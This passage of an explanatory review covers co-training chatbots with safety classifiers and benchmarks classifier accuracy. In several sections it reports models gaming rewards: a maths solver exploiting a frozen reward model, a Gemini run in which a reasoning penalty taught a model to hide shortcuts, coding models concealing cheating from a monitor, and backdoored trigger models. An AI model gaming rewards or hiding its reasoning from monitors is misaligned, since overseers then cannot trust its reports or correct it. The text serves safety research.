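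With the frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the average reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1. The solver had found ways to earn high rewards for wrong answers. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The table gives final accuracy on MATH500 for two solvers.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
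|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 34.88% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |

Both solvers collapsed when trained with a fixed reward model, but improved when the reward model was updated during training. On the Qwen model, the updated reward model beat the answer-checking program by only half a point, or two or three problems in 500. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that updating prevents a collapse, but weak evidence that a learned evaluator is worth using where a program can check the answers.

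A test on a fixed set of solutions could not have predicted the collapse. The reward model that the solver exploited classified 89.4% of such a set correctly before training began, and the updated version, which the solver didn't exploit, stayed at about 89.7% throughout. A reply classifier's recall on saved replies could similarly fail to predict whether a chatbot will learn to evade it.

The answer-checking program made the updates possible. The solutions it accepts are almost always right. On one test, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it misses correct answers in unexpected formats, and it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, a recall of 63%. Of the solutions it rejected, 28% were correct, so Hong and colleagues couldn't treat its rejections as wrong answers. Instead, they had another language model alter an accepted solution to reach a wrong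 answer, then used the program to check that the result no longer matched the reference. The reward model learned to score the original above the altered copy.

The reward model learned from the current solver's correct solutions and from manufactured errors, without needing examples of the solver's actual tricks labelled as wrong. A chatbot developer could do something similar by taking a safe reply from the current chatbot and having another model write an unsafe version, much like the matched pairs that fixed HaloGuard. People or a judge model would have to confirm that the first reply is safe and the second unsafe, except for narrow harms such as revealing a particular password. Hong and colleagues list the need for clear correctness criteria as a limitation.

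Labeling speed also matters. The program labels solutions at every step, whereas people might label one batch of replies a week. The classifier is frozen between batches, so the chatbot may pass the equivalent of step 120 without anyone noticing. A judge model labels fast enough to prevent that, but the chatbot then learns the judge's mistakes too.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train a detector on that text as well. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to what a model wrote while reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent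 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

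A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 while the total rose.

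Screening replies differs from screening reasoning because the reply itself does the harm. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it, but a chatbot that removes everything harmful from a reply has made the reply safe. To evade a reply classifier, it has to write something that the classifier passes but that still harms or helps the user do harm, which is harder. Training against a reply classifier would therefore probably lead to evasion less easily than the Gemini result suggests. That result does apply directly when a developer also scores the reasoning, as the Qwen Team did with Qwen3Guard.

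### The dispute over training on detectors

Some researchers conclude that developers should keep their detectors out of training. A developer has only a few independent ways to detect misbehaviour, and each becomes less trustworthy once the model has learned to satisfy it. Google does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why. Wehner and Fritz note that training against the tools that reveal a model's internal workings is called "The Most Forbidden Technique".

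Earlier work supports this caution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training, models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. The survey also discusses models that Hubinger and colleagues built to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. In some cases, training on adversarial examples made those models better at recognising the trigger and concealing the behaviour.

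The opposing view is that a detector can't improve the model unless it is used in training, and that an outdated detector should be updated. Hong and colleagues' results are the best support for this view. Cost is another argument for using the detector in training, and Cundy and Gleave expect it to persuade many developers whatever the risks. Suppose 1% of 100,000 replies are unsafe, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 800 unsafe replies and 990 safe ones. Experts who review those 1,790 replies will find 800 unsafe ones to train on, compared with about 18 if they review the same number chosen at random.

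If a chatbot always runs behind its filter, Korbak and colleagues' result implies that training it on a frozen classifier makes the delivered replies no safer than resampling the flagged ones would, and the training could make the filter less reliable. The case for training is stronger when people will run the chatbot without a filter, or when the developer can keep updating the classifier with trustworthy labels.

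Updating both models also carries a risk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that they may "converge on a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". In safety training, the chatbot would give unsafe replies and the classifier would pass them, because the label source wrongly labels them safe. To prevent this, the survey recommends outside human preference data or a direct contest between the two models. A contest alone seems inadequate for safety, because the classifier can learn to catch only what the label source labels unsafe. None of the experiments has shown a co-trained chatbot and reply classifier reaching this state, but if they did, the training loop's own measurements would indicate success.

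Much of the disagreement goes away if developers treat each type of detector separately. Training on reply classifiers is reasonable when fresh labels are plentiful, because the harm is in the text and people can examine it. Monitors of reasoning are much harder to replace once a model has learned to tailor its reasoning to them, and the evidence for keeping them out of training is stronger. Probes fall somewhere in between. Wehner and Fritz found that their probes still worked after DPO, but they cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade standard probes, although other probe designs held up better.

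### How well the safeguards work

Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, training methods that limit exploration, and extra monitoring by detectors not used in the labelling. Their experiments support the first three, but they didn't test the fourth.

The KL penalty is the easiest to apply, but it protects less when the reward model is better at recognising undetected lies. By Korbak and colleagues' formula, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at Cundy and Gleave's default setting of β = 0.1. A kind of lie that the reference model told in one reply per million would rise to about 2% of replies, and one told in one reply per thousand would rise to about 96%. The penalty probably worked as well as it did because the reward model identified undetected lies only some of the time.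 A better reward model would need a stronger penalty, which also prevents useful learning.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that models often exploit their rewards even under strict KL limits, because a small change in wording or tone can be enough. Hong and colleagues' frozen run collapsed despite a KL penalty, but the penalty was weak. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the largest developers could use penalties as strong as the ones in their own experiments, because training for reasoning models has moved towards weaker penalties.

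Limiting exploration worked well in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where no DPO run produced near-constant lying. A chatbot that learns only from a fixed set of pairs has little chance to discover what the detector misses. Co-training gives it more chances, because each round collects new replies from the current chatbot. Any that evade the classifier can enter the next set of pairs as the better reply, so several rounds of DPO may gradually teach the chatbot to evade it, as reinforcement learning can in one run. Cundy and Gleave ran DPO only once on a fixed dataset, so their figure of 25% isn't an upper limit for repeated rounds. Limiting exploration also usually produces worse chatbots than methods that learn from the model's own replies.

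If the training classifier's scores improve but a held-out classifier's do not, this can be an early warning that the chatbot is learning to evade detection. The held-out classifier is only useful for this if it makes different mistakes from the training classifier. Wehner and Fritz trained their held-out probes on separate examples, and the probes differed considerably from one another, but the same text classifier had labelled all the examples. Every probe could therefore miss the kinds of toxic reply that this classifier consistently missed, so a held-out classifier needs labels from another source. It also stops being held out in practice if a developer repeatedly changes the training until its score looks good, because the chatbot is then indirectly learning to satisfy it too.

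Fresh human labels are the strongest safeguard because people can recognise a failure that every classifier in the loop misses. When 93% of replies are lies, ten careful checks will almost certainly reveal the evasion, but rare failures are much harder to find. If people check 300 randomly chosen replies and find nothing unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Labellers also need the relevant facts. For the finance chief's question about the app, a labeller who hasn't read the incident log may well choose the reassuring answer over the truthful one.

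## Tests of how many unsafe replies classifiers catch

On a 2026 test of replies from reasoning models, the best open classifier caught 89% of the unsafe ones. In a separate comparison on older collections of replies, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught a little over half. The chatbots that wrote these replies had never trained against the classifiers, so the results show how well a classifier works before co-training begins.

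### Public tests

Three recent comparisons cover most of the open classifiers. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 on the output of reasoning models. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, wrote a test on finance, medicine and law, and trained a classifier for those fields. The table gives F1 on replies only. Its first two columns come from Lek and colleagues, except ExpGuard's score on BeaverTails (a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels), which comes from Choi and colleagues.

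| Classifier | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | TRACE, final replies | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 86.6% | 92.1% | 83.6% | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | – | – | 86.1% | – |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 84.1% | 94.7% | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | 82.2% | 92.8% | – | – |
| ExpGuard, 7 billion | 81.8% | – | – | 92.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 67.8% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 84.2% |
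| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 69.8% | 89.0% | 62.9% | – |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 68.8% | 86.7% | 57.9% | 9.3% |

The ranking changes from test to test. WildGuard leads on XSTest-Response but falls well behind on TRACE, and Llama Guard 3 scores higher than WildGuard on the specialist subjects but lower on every other test. The low scores on TRACE are worse than they look because 45% of its final replies are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 62%, about the same as Llama Guard 4's.

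*RealGuard* (2026) reports recall as well as F1. Across five collections of replies, Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of the unsafe replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% and WildGuard caught 72.3%.

Some low scores come from a badly placed threshold. On BeaverTails, the smallest ShieldGemma had an F1 of only 25.2% at the standard threshold of 0.5. Its average precision across all thresholds was 86.8%, so it ranked unsafe replies above safe ones fairly well but gave most unsafe replies probabilities below 0.5. ShieldGemma probably scored 9.3% on the specialist subjects partly because its developers designed it for four kinds of harm (sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), which don't include bad financial advice.

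Papers can also report different scores for the same classifier on tests with the same name. Llama Guard 3 scored about 68% on BeaverTails in all three papers that used it. But on SafeRLHF, it scored 45% in both *RealGuard* and *ExpGuard* and 89% in Lek and colleagues' comparison, while WildGuard scored 64% in the first two papers and 92% in the third. Lek and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 replies, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within one column are much safer than comparisons between papers. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also need care, because they use the better of the classifier's two modes on each test.

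Lenin and colleagues' HaloGuard 2.0, a small classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 83.6% on six collections of English replies. That was 2.6 points above the best of the other classifiers that score a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. A version for 17 languages scored 83.1%, compared with 78.1% for the best other classifier. Both results come from HaloGuard's developers.

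### Specialist subjects and written reasoning

A reply can be dangerous without containing any alarming words. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the chatbot explains step by step how to give a patient an intravenous feeding solution as an enema. The procedure risks infection and injury, but a reader without medical training might take the reply for ordinary nursing advice. Perspective API and a similar service from OpenAI each had an F1 score of 0.6% on replies of this kind.

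WildGuard scored 82.4% in finance and 83.1% in law, but only 62.8% in medicine. ExpGuard scored 96.7% in finance, 92.4% in law and 86.2% in medicine. Three language models labelled the test by majority vote, and people with banking experience then checked the financial part. Their labels for replies agreed almost perfectly with the models'. No experts checked the medical or legal parts, where the models may have made the same mistakes as each other.

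Specialist training data contributes little to ExpGuard's lead on replies. When Choi and colleagues retrained the classifier without that data, F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but F1 on replies fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. One possible reason is that the harmful replies came from an older chatbot that complied with most requests, while a different model wrote the refusals. A classifier may be able to tell the two kinds of reply apart without knowing any medicine. If so, the test is too easy, and replies that mixed sound advice with one dangerous dose would be much harder to classify.

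TRACE tests reasoning models, whose written reasoning can contain unsafe details even when the final reply refuses. Wu and colleagues gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to two models with safety training and to copies of those models altered to remove their tendency to refuse. They kept 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and reply, and three larger models voted on the labels.

YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, did best on the final replies, missing 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 14.8% of the safe ones. On the reasoning, it missed 13.7% and flagged 15.8%. Most other classifiers' performance dropped more. The average F1 of all 18 fell from 70.5% on final replies to 66.3% on reasoning, and WildGuard's fell from 69.9% to 59.6%. This drop matters for any product that shows users the reasoning. All 18 also did badly when the prompts were disguised in one particular way. YuFeng-XGuard's F1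 on the final replies to those prompts was 35.2%.

Most of these models classified prompts better than replies, with an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts. A developer who chose a filter by its prompt score would therefore overestimate how well it classifies replies.

### Whether the classifier reads the reply

HaloGuard's developers found that its first version mostly judged the prompt rather than the reply, and Lek and colleagues found the same problem in several published classifiers. Lek's team paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and instructed each classifier to judge only the reply. A classifier that did this properly would give nearly the same verdicts both times.

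| Classifier | Increase in replies flagged when the prompt became unsafe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 percentage points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

Changing the prompt caused Qwen3Guard to raise 106 more false alarms on the same 250 replies. The test assumes that each reply is equally safe after either prompt. That may not hold for every short reply, but a few exceptions couldn't explain an increase that large.

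ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging replies, which almost eliminates the problem. LLaDA-Guard reduces it by changing what the classifier calculates. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an exchange is unsafe are the sum of three terms:

log [ P(reply | prompt, unsafe) / P(reply | prompt, safe) ]

\+ log [ P(prompt | unsafe) / P(prompt | safe) ]

\+ log [ P(unsafe) / P(safe) ]

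The second term is the evidence from the prompt alone. An ordinary classifier learns the sum of both terms, so an alarming prompt raises the score whatever the reply contains. LLaDA-Guard uses only the first term. It hides some of the reply's words and measures how well it can fill them in, first with the reply labeled "unsafe" and then with it labeled "safe". The prompt stays visible, so LLaDA-Guard can still use it to interpret the reply.

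With their method of filling in words, Lek and colleagues' network scored an F1 of 92.8% on XSTest-Response. The same network scored 85.1% when it gave a direct verdict. The comparison favours their method because they had trained the network to fill in words.

A classifier can pass the fixed-reply test and still be bad at catching unsafe replies. One that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, and ShieldGemma passes despite scoring poorly on TRACE. HaloGuard's matched pairs are a stricter test because they include unsafe replies as well as safe ones.

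This mistake can be fairly harmless in a two-stage system, because the user loses little when the filter replaces one refusal with another. It matters more in co-training. If the classifier gives every reply to a certain prompt a score of 0.9, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out in Korbak and colleagues' reweighting formula, so the generator learns nothing about which replies to that prompt are safe. It would learn most on prompts where the score depends on the reply, and those may not be the dangerous ones.

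### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

The best evidence on filters for a commercial chatbot comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The system covers a narrow range of extreme harms, mainly those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions on every subject in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then have these examples translated and paraphrased, and use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They also add harmless conversations written by contractors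 to limit false alarms.

The reply classifier learns to predict, at every token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. Early in training, each prediction is scored separately. Later, the highest prediction so far is scored instead, because a single flag stops the reply for good.

To retrain the classifiers, the developers revise the constitution, generate new data and train again. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody got the first version to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless in a product. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model.

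The new system blocked more than 95% of attacks of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The developers had used their collection of attacks to help choose the thresholds, so the 95% figure is probably slightly optimistic.

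That figure covers both classifiers together, so it isn't the recall of the reply classifier. In a smaller test on a sample of attacks from the first version's trial, 14% succeeded against the chatbot's safety training alone, 2% after the developers added the prompt classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply classifier stopped roughly three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier.

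#### Scoring the prompt and reply together

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, each given only the text it checked. Without the prompt, the reply classifier missed replies that called reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and then the reply as it is generated. They then reduced the computation needed, first by having a small classifier pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one, and later by using a probe on the chatbot's own activations for the first check.

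In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Costs are relative to the earlier design.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
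| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Having the classifier read the prompt and reply together roughly halved the rate of serious failures and halved refusals. The drop in refusals is convincing, but the drop in serious failures could be chance because there were only two failures. The combined classifier also used a larger model than the old reply classifier, so some of the gain may come from size. Still, it makes sense that reading both would help, so hiding the prompt would be a poor solution to the problem Lek and colleagues found. Instead, training has to stop the classifier from judging by the prompt alone.

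The final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the chatbot, according to Anthropic. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system refuses about one in 110 of those exchanges. The probe and the separate classifier work better together than either does alone. On attacks collected earlier, they agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, so each caught some of what the other missed.

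All of this retraining improved the classifiers without training the chatbots against them. For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using classifier scores while the chatbot writes and training chatbots to resist attempts to disguise their output. If a developer trained the chatbot further, the probe would probably need retraining too, because its inputs are the chatbot's activations, which the training would change.

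### Why most flags can be wrong

Unsafe replies are rare in ordinary use, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 800 unsafe replies and lets 200 through. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 safe replies, so only about 7% of its 10,790 flags are correct.

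The table compares this with three other cases, again for a million replies.

| Case | Unsafe replies caught | Unsafe replies delivered | Safe replies blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Same recall, 0.05% false positives | 800 | 200 | 500 | 62% |
| First filter, but only 100 unsafe replies | 80 | 20 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
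| YuFeng-XGuard's rates on TRACE | 894 | 106 | 147,452 | 0.6% |

The third case is what successful co-training would look like. The chatbot writes a tenth as many unsafe replies and delivers a tenth as many, but fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies is unsafe. Anyone reviewing the flags might conclude that the classifier had got worse, although it hadn't changed. The developer could then raise the threshold to block fewer safe replies, but this would also let through more of the remaining unsafe ones.

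The last case is too pessimistic about YuFeng-XGuard. Many of TRACE's safe replies answer harmful prompts, and such replies are harder to classify than everyday conversation, so the classifier's false positive rate in ordinary use should be lower. TRACE scores don't measure that rate, so a developer would have to measure it on ordinary traffic.

Low precision is also the reason for checking suspicious exchanges twice. A false alarm in Anthropic's first check uses a little extra computing, and the user is refused an answer only if the second check makes the same mistake. That system has a refusal rate of 0.05%, but it screens for only a few extreme harms. Keeping the rate that low would be much harder if the filter also had to judge insults, medical advice and self-harm.

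### Testing a chatbot that has trained against its classifier

Hong and colleagues' maths experiment showed that a benchmark score can't reveal evasion, because it comes from saved replies that the trained chatbot may no longer write. Scores can also differ between chatbots that weren't trained to evade a classifier. On TRACE, ShieldGemma's F1 was 62.0% on final replies from the Qwen models and 51.2% on those from the Gemma models. For the stronger classifiers, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, each one's scores on the two groups differed by less than two points. Changing the chatbot is a milder test than training it with rewards for getting past a particular classifier. Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new formats. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that every public classifier they tested gave badly wrong probabilities on at least one unfamiliar format, such as the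 record of an agent's actions.

Tests on prompts have a related problem. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave a chatbot 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and set each classifier to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Among the indirect requests, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of those the chatbot refused but only 26% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% and 4%. Catching a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway prevents no unsafe reply, so average recall made these classifiers look more useful than they were. Reply classifiers can read the answer, which should help, but their average recall can still mislead if the test is full of replies that the chatbot no longer writes.

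A test that would reveal evasion has to use new replies:

1. Choose prompts that neither model trained on, some provocative and some ordinary.
2. Have the chatbot from before the training and the chatbot from after it answer all of them.
3. Pass both sets of replies through the same classifier at the same threshold.
4. Have people label a random sample of the replies that passed, without telling them which version wrote each one.
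5. Compare the share of all replies that were both unsafe and delivered.

If a larger share of delivered replies is unsafe with the trained chatbot, training has made the filtered system less safe, whatever the benchmark score. The comparison uses delivered replies because the classifier's recall can fall to zero even when the chatbot is improving. The developer needs to label blocked replies only if they also want to count false alarms.

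Testing with provocative prompts keeps the number of replies to label manageable. If about 1% of the original chatbot's replies to these prompts were unsafe and got through, a developer would need roughly 2,300 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. On ordinary traffic, where the rate in the example above was 200 in a million, detecting a doubling with the same probability would take over a hundred thousand replies from each version.

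Using a model instead of people to label replies would be cheaper but introduces its own errors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one judge model grade the same chatbots under 12 wordings of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, mostly because of small changes in phrasing. Keeping the instructions identical for both versions of the chatbot removes that source of error, but the judge may still handle the two versions differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judges become less reliable when replies come from a different model or follow an attack. A chatbot that has just trained against a classifier is in effect a different model, so people should label at least part of the sample from each version.
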